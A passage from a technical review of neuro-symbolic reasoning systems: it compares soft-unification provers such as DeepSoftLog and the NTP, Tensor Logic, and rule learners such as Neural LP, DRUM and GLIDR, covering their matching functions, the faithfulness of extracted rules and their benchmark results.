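The paper that introduces DeepSoftLog compares it with four earlier systems. Three of these are Bousi∼Prolog, a version of Prolog in which the user supplies the similarities; WHIRL, a database language that joins tables by comparing text; and LRNN, which builds neural networks from logical rules.

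| System | Requirements it fails, by their account |
|---|---|
| WHIRL and the NTP | All except connectedness |
| LRNN | Being well-defined and non-redundant |
| Bousi∼Prolog | Being effectively optimizable and, with some settings, non-redundant or connected |
| DeepSoftLog | None |

The colours show why the NTP fails. A direct match of white with black scores 0.25, but the detour through grey scores min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, so the detour wins. This also makes the scores depend on how someone writes the program. One program might contain the rule same(x, x) ← colour(x) and a list of the three colours. Another might replace the rule with the facts same(white, white), same(grey, grey) and same(black, black). In ordinary logic they are equivalent. Asked whether same(white, black) holds, the NTP gives 0.25 with the rule and 0.5 with the facts, because it can match both colours with grey. (Maene and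 De Raedt's theorem says that the problem affects "linear" rules, which don't repeat a variable in the head. Their own example repeats one, so they presumably mean non-linear rules.)

If match scores are combined by taking their minimum, no matching function can be both non-redundant and connected. Non-redundancy requires the direct match between two symbols to score at least as high as the weaker of the two matches that link them through any third symbol. Connectedness requires some third symbol to match each of the two better than they match each other. Multiplying the scores removes the conflict. The NTP's similarity, exp(−distance), then works, because multiplying two such scores adds the distances, and the distance through a third symbol is never shorter than the direct distance.

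NLProlog isn't in the comparison, but it fails two of the tests. It trains only the best proof, and with its rescaled cosine, an indirect match can score higher than a direct one even when scores are multiplied. For example, two phrases whose vectors are 120° apart match at 0.25, below the cutoff. A phrase halfway between them matches each at 0.75, so a proof that can use it scores 0.56 and passes.

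### Matches as random facts

DeepSoftLog extends ProbLog, a language that gives each fact a probability and treats the facts as independent. A match between two embedded symbols becomes one more random fact, written with ≃. In this example the database mentions earthquakes but the rule mentions landslides:

```
0.2 :: event(earthquake)
0.5 :: hearsAlarm(mary)
0.5 :: landslide ≃ earthquake
alarm ← event(landslide)
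calls(x) ← alarm ∧ hearsAlarm(x)
```

Mary calls if there is an earthquake, the earthquake counts as a landslide, and she hears the alarm. The probability that all three conditions hold is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Adding the scores of several proofs can give too high a probability. Suppose that an earthquake (probability 0.2) and a landslide (0.1) can each set off the alarm, with no approximate matching. The two proofs of Mary calling score 0.10 and 0.05. Their sum, 0.15, counts the case of both disasters twice. The correct answer is (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.14. Exact calculations like this quickly become too slow for large programs, so DeepSoftLog can also limit the search to the most promising proofs. As Maene and De Raedt acknowledge, keeping only the best few violates the fourth requirement again.

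The matching function uses the angle between two vectors of length 1:

```
s(x, y) = exp(−c · arccos |x · y|)
```

The user sets the scale c. With c = 3, vectors 10° apart have a match score of 0.59, vectors 30° apart 0.21, and vectors at right angles 0.009. The absolute value makes vectors at right angles the least similar, which leaves room for many mutually dissimilar symbols. The absolute value also makes opposite vectors match perfectly. There is no cutoff, so every pair of embedded symbols matches to some degree.

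The two colour programs still give different answers, though Maene and De Raedt don't discuss this. With the rule, the probability of same(white, black) is 0.25. With the facts, the question succeeds if white matches black or if both match grey, so the probability is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.44. Maene and De Raedt's proof of the first requirement treats matches as ordinary random facts, so the two programs disagree when white and black both match grey but don't match each other.

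*Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence in Logic Programs* (Maene and Tsamoura, 2025) addresses this problem by assigning probabilities to ways of sorting all the symbols into groups of equivalents, so if white and black both match grey, they also match each other. The project page, *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence*, reports results up to 42% higher than those of DeepSoftLog and three versions of the NTP.

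### DeepSoftLog's experiments

DeepSoftLog scored much higher than the NTP on the Countries data, using the NTP's rule templates. The scores measure how well a system ranks true facts above false ones, with a maximum of 100.

| System | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 90.9 | 87.4 | 56.7 |
| Greedy NTP | 100.0 | 90.8 | 87.7 |
| CTP | 100.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| DeepSoftLog | 100.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 |

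To test the requirements, Maene and De Raedt replaced the probabilities with the NTP's minimum and maximum, and the score on S2 fell from 97.7 to 23.7. With a matching function that violates non-redundancy instead, it fell to 28.3. These drops probably overstate the effect of violating the requirements, because the NTP also uses the minimum and maximum and scored 87.4 on the same task. The training settings must have suited DeepSoftLog much better than the altered versions. However, sparse training signals are still a recognised problem. In *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, Cui, Chionh and colleagues (2025) name them as a main reason why NTPs are hard to train.

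The paper doesn't print the rules that DeepSoftLog learned for Countries. Its most readable result comes from an experiment in which DeepSoftLog learned simple machines that read a string of handwritten digits and accept or reject it. A template leaves the states and transitions blank, and after training a reader can look up which state follows which. DeepSoftLog beat a recurrent neural network on all three tasks, but its results varied widely. For strings that repeat "01", it averaged 83.9 with a standard deviation of 25.9 over ten runs, so a reader would need to check each learned machine. In another experiment, DeepSoftLog added handwritten numbers of up to 100 digits using rules that the programmers supplied.

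### Many facts in one array

*Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) proposes a programming language in which every statement is an equation between arrays of numbers. A relation such as parentOf is a table with a 1 for every pair in the relation and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix product of this table with itself gives, for each pair (x, y), the number of people z such that x is a parent of z and z is a parent of y. Replacing every positive count with 1 gives the grandparent relation. Up to this point, the calculation is ordinary Datalog.

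To reason with embeddings, Domingos represents each object as a random unit vector and each set as the sum of its members' vectors. The dot product of this sum with the vector of an object A indicates whether A is in the set. If it is, A's own vector contributes exactly 1, and the other members' vectors contribute noise.

The squares of a unit vector's d entries add up to 1, so they average 1/d. The dot product of a random unit vector with any other unit vector therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d. Adding N independent such dot products gives a variance of N/d, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(N/d). Domingos states this result and places the cutoff at ½, halfway between the values for absent and present.

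For a relation, each fact R(x, y) contributes a d × d table containing the product of every entry of x with every entry of y. The program adds these tables and reads back a pair (A, B) like this:

```
D[A, B] = sum over all facts R(x, y) of (x · A)(y · B)
```

Domingos doesn't give the noise for this case, but the same reasoning works. A fact that shares neither name with the question contributes the product of two small random numbers, with a variance of 1/d². A fact that shares one name contributes a single random number, with a variance of 1/d. If k of the N facts share one name with the question, the standard deviation is

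```
√( k/d + (N − k)/d² )
```

Suppose a program stores 1,000 facts of the form succ(0, 1), succ(1, 2) and so on, using vectors of 100 entries. Nearly every false pair shares a name with two facts, so the standard deviation of its score is √(0.02 + 0.0998) = 0.35. The cutoff of ½ is only 1.44 standard deviations above zero, and about 7% of false pairs exceed it. With about a million pairs, some 74,000 false facts would be read back along with the 1,000 true ones. With 1,000 entries per vector, the standard deviation falls to 0.055, which puts the cutoff nine standard deviations above zero and practically eliminates errors.

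Applying rules to these arrays adds more noise. Domingos suggests reading out the derived facts at intervals, applying the cutoff and embedding the cleaned-up facts again. If this happens after every rule and the vectors are long enough, then with very high probability the program derives the same facts as Datalog.

### What the temperature does

Random vectors keep different things apart, whereas learned vectors place similar things close together. Conclusions about one thing then carry over to others in proportion to their similarity. Domingos calls this analogical reasoning and controls it with a temperature T, by passing the result of each equation through

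```
σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))
```

Tensor Logic says that at temperature T = 0 things match only themselves, so reasoning is purely deductive, while a higher T lets less similar things share conclusions. Each rule can have its own temperature, such as 0 for a mathematical truth and a high value for weak evidence.

The formula doesn't quite do this, because it gives ½ at x = 0 whatever the temperature, and as T approaches 0 it turns every positive x into 1. Even a similarity of 0.1 would become a perfect match. Subtracting the cutoff of ½ from x first would help, as the table shows.

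| Similarity x | As printed, T near 0 | With cutoff ½, T near 0 | With cutoff ½, T = 0.1 | With cutoff ½, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Even with the cutoff, two different things with a similarity of 0.9 count as identical near T = 0. Reasoning is exact only if the vectors of different things are almost at right angles, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) also points out. Learning similar vectors for similar things makes that condition harder to meet. The same paper warns that reasoning at a temperature above 0 is not probabilistic inference, so the 0.27 in the table is not a probability in DeepSoftLog's sense.

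### Which claims have been tested

Domingos reports no experiments. Shah and Zadrozny (2026) ran three in *Implementing Tensor Logic*. In one, they computed all the ancestors in a biblical family tree by repeated matrix multiplication, deriving 33,945 ancestor links from 1,727 parent–child links. The result passed their checks for completeness, which confirms that the array equations can carry out Datalog. This experiment didn't use embeddings.

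They then trained vectors and matrices on which city is the capital of which country and which country lies in which region. Multiplying the two matrices gave the correct region for all seven capitals listed in the paper, although the training data never linked capitals to regions.

Only the last experiment added up embedded facts as Domingos proposes. On FB15k-237, which has 272,115 training facts from Freebase, the method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.307, compared with 0.478 for a recent leading system. On 1,000 questions that it could answer by following two links, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.335, and it ranked the right answer first 24% of the time.

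These tests measure ranking, so they don't involve the cutoff of ½ and give little evidence about whether the system asserts only what follows from its rules. Shah and Zadrozny also didn't test the noise formula or how temperature affects deduction. Domingos's claim that reasoning at a low temperature is immune to hallucinations and his suggestion that rounding learned arrays to 0s and 1s would produce invented predicates both remain untested.

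### SoftReason's blended rules

*SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) computes each predicate's vector from its written description. The system answers questions about people in photographs, using 100 relations from Wikidata. Each of its eight channels works like a rule with two conditions, but each condition is a weighted average of all 100 predicates, with weights from a softmax, rather than a single predicate.

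AbdAlmageed doesn't print any rules. The paper shows that a channel becomes an ordinary chain rule if all its weight falls on one predicate per blank, but it doesn't report whether this ever happened. Printing the rules in full would mean listing 1,600 weights for the conditions alone. The weights that connect channels to conclusions also change with each question, so there is no fixed set of rules to print.

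Even a channel with all its weight on single predicates would differ from a Datalog rule. A Datalog rule holds if a single z links x to y, while SoftReason averages over all the candidates for z. If one of 20 candidates scores 0.9 and the rest score 0, the result is 1 − 0.1^(1/20) = 0.11.

SoftReason answered 94.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 62.4% for the best earlier system in the same setting. AbdAlmageed takes its 98.2% accuracy on two-step questions as evidence that the channels contribute to the reasoning. It is hard to know how much they contribute without a version that lacks them, like the version of NLProlog without rules.

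### Reproducing a match by hand

| System | What a reader needs in order to check a match | Source of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cetoli's reasoner | The two vectors and the threshold printed in the rule | Training, with a fixed minimum |
| NLProlog | The two adjusted vectors, λ, the proof's score so far, and whether scores are multiplied | The user |
| DeepSoftLog | The two vectors and the scale c | None |
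| Tensor Logic | The two vectors, the temperature and, for superposed facts, the whole array | Fixed at ½ |
| SoftReason | The weights of all 100 predicates and the current score of each possible fact | None |

Nobody can compare vectors with hundreds of entries by eye, so a usable printout would have to list the matches. A fixed cutoff can make that list short. *Similarity-based Reasoning in Qualified Logic Programming* (2010) describes a method that produces an ordinary logic program by replacing every symbol with the class of symbols similar to it at level λ or above, which requires that the classes don't overlap. NLProlog's similarity isn't transitive, so its classes can overlap, and the printout would have to list the matching pairs one by one. If the prover multiplies scores, the reader also needs each pair's score, because a proof can be rejected even when each of its matches is acceptable.

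DeepSoftLog has such a translation. Maene and De Raedt prove that listing every match as a ProbLog fact with its probability preserves the program's meaning, so a reader with the list could reproduce any exact answer. The length of the list depends on what the programmer embeds. Embedding the 272 places in the Countries data would produce 36,856 pairs, and embedding only the relations and the blanks in the rules far fewer.

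## Neural LP and DRUM: rules that explain few of the predictions

Neural LP and DRUM learn weights for predicates that already have names, so their rules don't need decoding. Neither system compares vectors to decide whether a fact satisfies a condition. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, and *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) modified it. Both systems print readable rules, but on standard benchmarks these rules derive only a small part of the models' predictions.

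### Following links by multiplying matrices

Like Tensor Logic, both systems store each predicate as a table of 0s and 1s, called an adjacency matrix. To answer a question about Alice, the program starts with a list that has a 1 for Alice and 0s elsewhere, then multiplies it by one table after another. Suppose Alice has been in contact with Bob and Carol, who both have a diagnosis of flu:

```
                 alice   bob   carol   flu
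start              1      0      0      0
after contact      0      1      1      0
after diagnose     0      0      0      2
```

The 2 means that two paths lead from Alice to flu. The multiplication has applied the following rule and counted its matches:

```
diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y)
```

This is a chain rule, because each condition starts at the variable where the previous one ended. There are too many possible chains to give each one its own trainable weight. FB15K-237 has 237 relations, or 474 if a chain can also follow them backwards, which allows 474² = 224,676 chains of two conditions for each conclusion.

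Neural LP instead puts weights on the predicates at each step. It multiplies by a weighted sum of all the tables,

```
a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … + aₙMₙ
```

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. A small recurrent network produces them from the predicate in the question. Suppose that for questions about diagnoses, step 1 gives 0.5 to contact and 0.5 to siblingOf, and step 2 gives everything to diagnose. Multiplying out the two sums gives two chains, one through contacts and one through siblings, each with a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

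To allow rules of different lengths, each step starts from a weighted average of all earlier results, and the final answer is another weighted average. A rule's score is the product of all the weights along its route. For a rule with three conditions, the score has seven factors: three for the predicates, three for the starting points and one for the final average. The extraction program computes the score for every route and prints the rule if its score exceeds the extraction threshold.

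Because the weights refer only to predicates, a trained model also works for people, places and other entities that were absent from its training data. When Yang and colleagues tested this on WordNet, a database of word meanings, Neural LP ranked the right answer in the top ten for 94.5% of questions. TransE, which learns a vector for each entity, did so for 0.01%.

### The numbers beside the rules

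Among the rules that Yang and colleagues print are these:

```
1.00  marriage_location(x, y) ← nationality(x, z) ∧ contains(z, y)
0.35  marriage_location(x, y) ← nationality(x, y)
0.24  marriage_location(x, y) ← place_lived(x, z) ∧ contains(z, y)
```

The top rule, read as Datalog, implies that a person marries in every town of their home country. In Neural LP, the rule only raises the scores of those towns, which is reasonable for a ranking task.

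Each rule's number is its score divided by the highest score for the same conclusion, so the best rule always gets 1.00, even if its score is 0.01. A reader therefore can't tell from the number whether a rule is strong enough to produce a prediction by itself.

Yang and colleagues describe Neural LP as learning a distribution over rules, so they don't replace the weights with a single choice after training. They define an answer's score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply it. Under that definition, each rule would count once, but the matrix products add its confidence once for every match. If Alice has two infected contacts, the contact rule adds 1.0 to her flu score instead of 0.5.

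### Why DRUM uses several sub-models

Putting weights on steps instead of on whole rules has a side effect. Suppose two correct rules say that an uncle is a parent's brother or an aunt's husband, and the model gives 0.6 to brotherOf and 0.4 to husbandOf at step 1, and 0.6 to parentOf and 0.4 to auntOf at step 2. It then also learns the two other combinations:

| Rule body for uncleOf(x, y) | Weight | Correct? |
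|---|---|---|
| brotherOf(x, z) ∧ parentOf(z, y) | 0.36 | Yes |
| husbandOf(x, z) ∧ parentOf(z, y) | 0.24 | No, x is the father or stepfather |
| brotherOf(x, z) ∧ auntOf(z, y) | 0.24 | Not always, x may be the father |
| husbandOf(x, z) ∧ auntOf(z, y) | 0.16 | Yes |

A false rule can outrank a correct one. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, any two learned rules of the same length are connected by a series of other rules, each differing from the next in one condition. None of these scores lower than the weaker of the two original rules. The proof replaces the conditions of each original rule, one at a time, with the highest-weighted predicate for that step. A rule's score is the product of its weights, so no replacement can lower it, and both series of replacements end at the same top rule. If two rules with three conditions each differ in every condition, at least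 two other rules therefore connect them.

Sadeghian and colleagues argue that Neural LP has the same limitation for rules of maximum length. On family data, its top rule for sons was that a son's brother is also a son. The next rule was that a person's brother is that person's son, an error they attribute to the condition the two rules share.

DRUM adds up the outputs of several sub-models, each with its own weights. One sub-model can learn the rule about a parent's brother and another the rule about an aunt's husband, without also learning rules that mix the two. With enough sub-models, DRUM can represent any set of chain rules without adding unwanted ones, though training may not find that solution. DRUM also has a predicate that links everything to itself, which fills the unused steps of short rules.

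With up to three conditions per rule, increasing the number of sub-models in DRUM from one to four raised its MRR from 0.91 to 0.95 on Family, from 0.77 to 0.80 on UMLS and from 0.57 to 0.61 on Kinship. Neural LP scored 0.88, 0.72 and 0.61 on the same datasets.

DRUM's lead on larger data is less certain. On FB15K-237 it scored 0.343 against Neural LP's 0.24, but with three conditions per rule instead of two. With two, DRUM scored 0.250. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural LP scored slightly higher under the same settings, with 0.242 against DRUM's 0.229.

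### A sound printout can be empty

Neural LP and DRUM were built to rank answers, so Tena Cucala and colleagues add a prediction threshold β to compare a model with its rules. They prove that the extracted rules are sound whenever the extraction threshold is at least β. Each extracted rule then has a weight above β, so a single match is enough to raise the conclusion's score above β. Other rules can only add to the score, because no weight is negative. Wang and colleagues prove the same for DRUM.

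Completeness is a different matter. Take the model that gives 0.5 each to the contact rule and the sibling rule, and set both thresholds to 0.75:

| Who has flu | Score of diagnose(alice, flu) | Model's prediction | Printed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contact | 0.5 | No | None |
| Two contacts | 1.0 | Yes | None |
| One contact and one sibling | 1.0 | Yes | None |

Neither rule has a weight above 0.75, so the program prints nothing, even though the model makes predictions. If the extraction threshold is lowered to 0.4, the program prints both rules, but they are unsound because each derives flu from a single infected contact or sibling.

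A longer Datalog rule can describe the last row by requiring both an infected contact and an infected sibling. But no Datalog program can describe the second row without getting the first one wrong. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove this with abstract predicates, and their short argument can be repeated for Alice.

Suppose some program derives her flu from these four facts:

```
contact(alice, bob)      diagnose(bob, flu)
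contact(alice, carol)    diagnose(carol, flu)
```

Replacing carol with bob everywhere leaves only the two facts about Bob. Datalog rules can't require two variables to stand for different things, so each step of the derivation still works after the replacement. (If the program mentions Carol by name, another person can be used as the second contact.) The program therefore derives Alice's flu from her contact with Bob alone, but the model does not predict flu in that case. So no extraction method can produce a faithful Datalog program for every Neural LP model.

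The extraction program also misses some rules that Datalog could express. In a model with two steps, a rule with one condition can use either step, so it has two routes. If each route has a weight of 0.3 and both thresholds are 0.5, one match gives a score of 0.6 and the model predicts the conclusion. But the program compares each route's weight with the threshold separately, so it prints neither. Adding the weights before comparing them would fix this.

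One could also print every chain with its exact weight and tell the reader to add up the weights of all matches. This would reproduce the model, but FB15K-237 would require hundreds of thousands of chains for each conclusion.

### How much the rules cover

To measure the gap in practice, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on 12 benchmarks, four each from FB15K-237, NELL-995 (facts that a program collected from the web) and WN18RR (relations between word meanings). Rules could have up to three conditions. They extracted rules at nine thresholds from 0.001 to 0.5, each time using the same threshold for prediction to keep the rules sound. They applied the model and the rules to the same incomplete test data and counted how many facts each derived.

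On the FB15K-237 and NELL-995 benchmarks, the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted. On WN18RR they typically derived 5% to 30%. This share was highest at low thresholds. On the first FB15K-237 benchmark, for example, it was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.001, 0.089% at 0.01 and zero at 0.5.

Much of this follows from how the weights combine. The score of a rule with three conditions is the product of seven weights, so if each weight is 0.5, the score is only 0.008. The scores of all routes to one conclusion also add up to 1, because the weights at each choice add up to 1. At a threshold of 0.1, the program can therefore print at most nine rules for each conclusion. The model is not limited to these rules when it makes predictions. A hundred matches of a rule with a score of 0.002 give a prediction a score of 0.2.

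Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement for DRUM with three sub-models and up to two conditions per rule. The rules derived at most 6.25% of the predictions on any of the same 12 benchmarks, at thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1. Oddly, most of the percentages lie between 4 and 6.25 at thresholds up to 0.01, and half still do at 0.1, whereas Neural LP's coverage fell steeply as the threshold rose.

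### Replacing sums with maxima

Tena Cucala and colleagues solve the problem with max-Neural-LP, which takes the maximum wherever Neural LP adds, both across the matches of a rule and across different rules. Alice's flu then scores 0.5 whether she has one infected contact or ten. The old extraction program gives a faithful set of rules for every max-Neural-LP model, provided that both thresholds are the same. If a fact scores above the threshold, a single match of a single route must have produced that score, and the program prints the rule for that route.

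The price is that weak pieces of evidence no longer add up. On these benchmarks, that seems to have cost nothing. Max-Neural-LP had the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on 11 of the 12. Most of the differences were small, but on the fourth NELL-995 benchmark it scored 60.7 and Neural LP only 12.3. (For the third, the paper lists an F1 score of 64.3, which repeats the accuracy. The precision and recall give 53.4.)

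The best prediction threshold for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001. A faithful printout has to include every rule that scores above this threshold, so it can contain up to 100,000 rules for each conclusion.

Rules that faithfully describe a model also reproduce its mistakes. On the first WN18RR benchmark, max-Neural-LP classified 30.9% of the test facts correctly and Neural LP 28.7%. Half of the test facts were true and half were false, so random guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time.

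### Rules that can count

Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to leave the model unchanged. If Datalog can't count, one can extend it with conditions that require two variables to differ. For a DRUM model that needs two infected contacts, this rule is exact:

```
diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y) ∧
                 contact(x, w) ∧ diagnose(w, y) ∧ z ≠ w
```

The rule assumes that different names always refer to different people. If the database also lists Bob as Robert, both the rule and the model count him as two contacts.

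Their algorithm produces a faithful set of such rules for any DRUM model. A model can count matches without limit, but the rules can stop at the number where a chain's matches exceed the threshold on their own. For a chain with a weight of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.1, that number is 11. If the chain has two conditions, the rule needs 22 conditions, plus 55 inequalities to ensure that all 11 matches are different.

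The model also adds up the contributions of different chains, so the algorithm has to check every combination of match counts. The Family data have 12 predicates, or 24 if chains can also run backwards, which gives 600 possible chains of one or two conditions. Even if each chain could match at most once, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations to check for each conclusion. The algorithm is a proof that a faithful translation exists, but nobody could run it on a model of that size.

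A more practical algorithm explains the predictions for one fixed dataset. For every fact the model predicts, it finds all the paths between the two entities, counts how often each chain of relations occurs, and writes a rule that requires those counts. The rules are sound on every dataset and complete on the chosen one. Extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark.

This would suit the doctor who wants to know why the model suggested flu for Alice, because her case is in the data. If the database changes, some new predictions may have no rule until someone runs the program again. The rules can also be long, because they list every path the program found, including those that hardly affected the score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the large number of conditions can make the rules hard to interpret.

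### Two restricted versions of DRUM

The same paper describes two simpler models. SMDRUM takes maxima within each sub-model but still adds the sub-models together. MMDRUM takes maxima throughout. Suppose a DRUM model has two sub-models. One follows the chain from a patient's symptom to a disease, the other follows the chain from a contact to that contact's diagnosis, and each chain has a weight of 0.3. The models then give these scores:

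| Evidence for a disease | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symptom | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two symptoms | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One symptom and one infected contact | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With a prediction threshold of 0.5, SMDRUM diagnoses a disease only if the patient has both a symptom and an infected contact, like the four-condition rule that Wang and colleagues gave as the proper explanation of Alice's flu. DRUM also makes the diagnosis from two symptoms. MMDRUM can't combine the two kinds of evidence, and it also can't learn that someone is a citizen of a country if they were born and live there.

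MMDRUM makes up for this by being easy to translate into rules. The rules are plain chains, and extracting them took less than three minutes on every benchmark. Extraction from SMDRUM can take exponential time, so Wang and colleagues ran it for a fixed period on the Family data and kept the rules it had found by then.

The F1 scores show what each restriction costs:

| Benchmark | Neural LP | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
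|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 42.6 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| FB15K-237 v2 | 48.5 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| FB15K-237 v3 | 55.1 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| FB15K-237 v4 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 23.0 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995 v2 | 68.9 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| NELL-995 v3 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 69.0 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| WN18RR v1 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 68.4 |
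| WN18RR v2 | 26.4 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| WN18RR v3 | 16.2 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| WN18RR v4 | 16.9 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| Family | 93.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

MMDRUM came within two points of DRUM on FB15K-237 and three of the NELL-995 benchmarks, and it did better than DRUM on Family. On WN18RR, it scored between 6 and 14 points lower than DRUM.

NELL-995 v1 is the exception. All of MMDRUM's positive predictions there were correct, but it found only 19% of the true facts, compared with 76% for DRUM. SMDRUM, which can't count matches either, still found 70%, so most of the loss came from no longer combining sub-models rather than from the inability to count. This benchmark is the smallest of the 12, with 14 predicates and 933 test facts.

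The extra power of SMDRUM doesn't always produce better rules. One of its rules for the Family data was:

```
son(x, y) ← brother(x, z) ∧ father(y, z) ∧ brother(x, w) ∧ son(w, y)
```

If x is the brother of z and y is the father of z, then x is the son of y unless x is only a half-brother of z, so the other two conditions add almost nothing. Wang and colleagues consider many of these longer rules irrelevant and suspect overfitting.

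A faithful translation also doesn't improve the rules. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Graph Neural Networks for Explainable Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, found that MMDRUM's rules had fairly low confidence on average across eight benchmarks, meaning that the rules' conditions often held in the data when their conclusions did not.

### GLIDR and rules that branch

Some rules can't be written as chains, such as a rule that requires the same intermediate person to satisfy three conditions. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) describes a system whose rules can branch and form loops. The user chooses the number of variables, and GLIDR places a slot between every pair, so four variables give six slots. Each slot has weights over all predicates, their inverses and an always-true predicate that leaves the slot blank when chosen.

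For each variable, GLIDR keeps a list of scores, one for each candidate the variable could stand for. The question fixes the first and last variables, for example as Alice and flu. GLIDR then passes scores forwards and backwards along the slots and gives each candidate the lowest score it receives. If any variable has no candidate with a score above zero, the rule fails. The overall score is the lowest of the variables' best scores.

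This procedure caps every score at 1, which Johnson and colleagues say prevents counting, at least when each slot contains a single predicate. Until then, the number of matches can still affect the score. For example, if the contact rule has full weight on contact and half on diagnose, their equations give Alice's flu a score of 0.25 with one infected contact and 0.5 with two, after one forward and one backward pass.

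GLIDR and a Datalog engine can also give different results for rules that contain loops. Suppose a rule requires x to work with three people who form a ring, in which a admires b, b admires c and c admires a. If x works with six people who form one large ring, each of them admires one person and is admired by another, so every local check succeeds and GLIDR would accept the rule. A Datalog engine running the same printed rule would reject it, because no three of the six form a ring.

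### Extracting GLIDR's rules

Johnson and colleagues print rules with a "top p" method, with p set to 0.25. For each slot, the program takes predicates from the highest weight down until together they hold a share p of the slot's weight, and joins them with "or". If the always-true predicate is among them, the slot is left blank. Under the usual definition of top p, an "or" appears only where no single predicate has a quarter of the weight, and the printed rule can omit up to three-quarters of a slot's weight.

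One of the rules for the Family data came out like this:

```
niece(x, y) ← niece(x, z) ∧ (aunt(y, x) ∨ uncle(y, x)) ∧ brother(y, z)
```

Despite the "or" in "aunt or uncle", y can only be an uncle, because y must also be someone's brother. Johnson and colleagues think this came from a conflict between two rules. "Aunt or uncle" covers every niece but also every nephew, so the rule needed other conditions to establish that x is female, and the ones the model learned fit only uncles.

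They tried several extraction methods and found that none worked best for all rules. They suggest searching for the best translation of each rule instead. The top-p rules lost a good deal of accuracy, as the MRR shows:

| Dataset | GLIDR, learned weights | GLIDR, extracted rules | DRUM, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Kinship | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

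Johnson and colleagues emphasise another measure, the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first. By that measure, GLIDR's learned weights beat all the other rule learners in the comparison, with 93.2% on Family. But the MRR can't be lower than this share, because each right answer ranked first contributes 1 to the average, and the MRR on Family is 0.90. The results on Kinship and UMLS have the same problem. The two measures may treat ties differently, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that GLIDR beat the other rule learners by this measure is doubtful.

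GLIDR is also slow at open questions because it must test every possible answer separately. Ranking the answers for FB15K-237 took about 40 hours on four A100 GPUs and gave an MRR of 0.20, below Neural LP's 0.24.

### Rule learners from 2026

Cheng and colleagues avoid the translation step. Their system, GRiD, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce whole rules. It starts from a random table of which relation connects which variables and corrects it step by step. The result is an explicit rule, such as this one, which can contain branches and loops:

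```
BornIn(x, z) ← WorksAt(x, y) ∧ GraduatedFrom(x, y) ∧ LocatedIn(y, z)
```

Training rewards rules that account for many known facts and whose conclusions are often in the data when their conditions hold. These measures have no gradient, but training can use them because it works by trial and error. The network only proposes rules, and the rules make the predictions, so a reader doesn't have to worry that a hidden model produced them.

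GRiD had a higher MRR than DRUM on Family (0.95 vs. 0.89), Kinship (0.67 vs. 0.33) and UMLS (0.83 vs. 0.55). The size of the lead is uncertain, since Sadeghian and colleagues reported about 0.80 for DRUM on UMLS. In the GRiD comparison, AnyBURL, a program that finds rules by sampling paths from the data, beat both Neural LP and DRUM on all five datasets where all three have scores. Mixing rules in a network is therefore not obviously worth the loss of a readable explanation.

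*ANDRE* keeps a trainable mixture but makes its parts easier to separate. For each predicate, the network learns whether to include it, negate it or leave it out, and extra loss terms push it towards a single option. *ANDRE* combines alternative rules with a smoothed maximum. With the sharpness set to 10, one rule at 0.5 and another at 0 give 0.497, and two rules at 0.5 give 0.5, so weak rules hardly reinforce each other. Because the maximum is smoothed, the exact guarantee for max-Neural-LP doesn't carry over.

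Another recent system takes the opposite approach. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) studied rules that classify the rows of data tables and found that most of the accuracy came from how the model weights its rules. Random rules with trained weights were more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested. Their system, FLARE, therefore learns simple rules and adds up the evidence from them. It beat the other rule learners by 7.7 to 12.4 points on one collection of datasets and performed about as well as random forests, which combine many decision trees. A reader of such a model needs the weights as much as the rules, because rules chosen at random can support accurate predictions without being sensible statements about the subject.

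## Graph neural networks that are equivalent to rule sets

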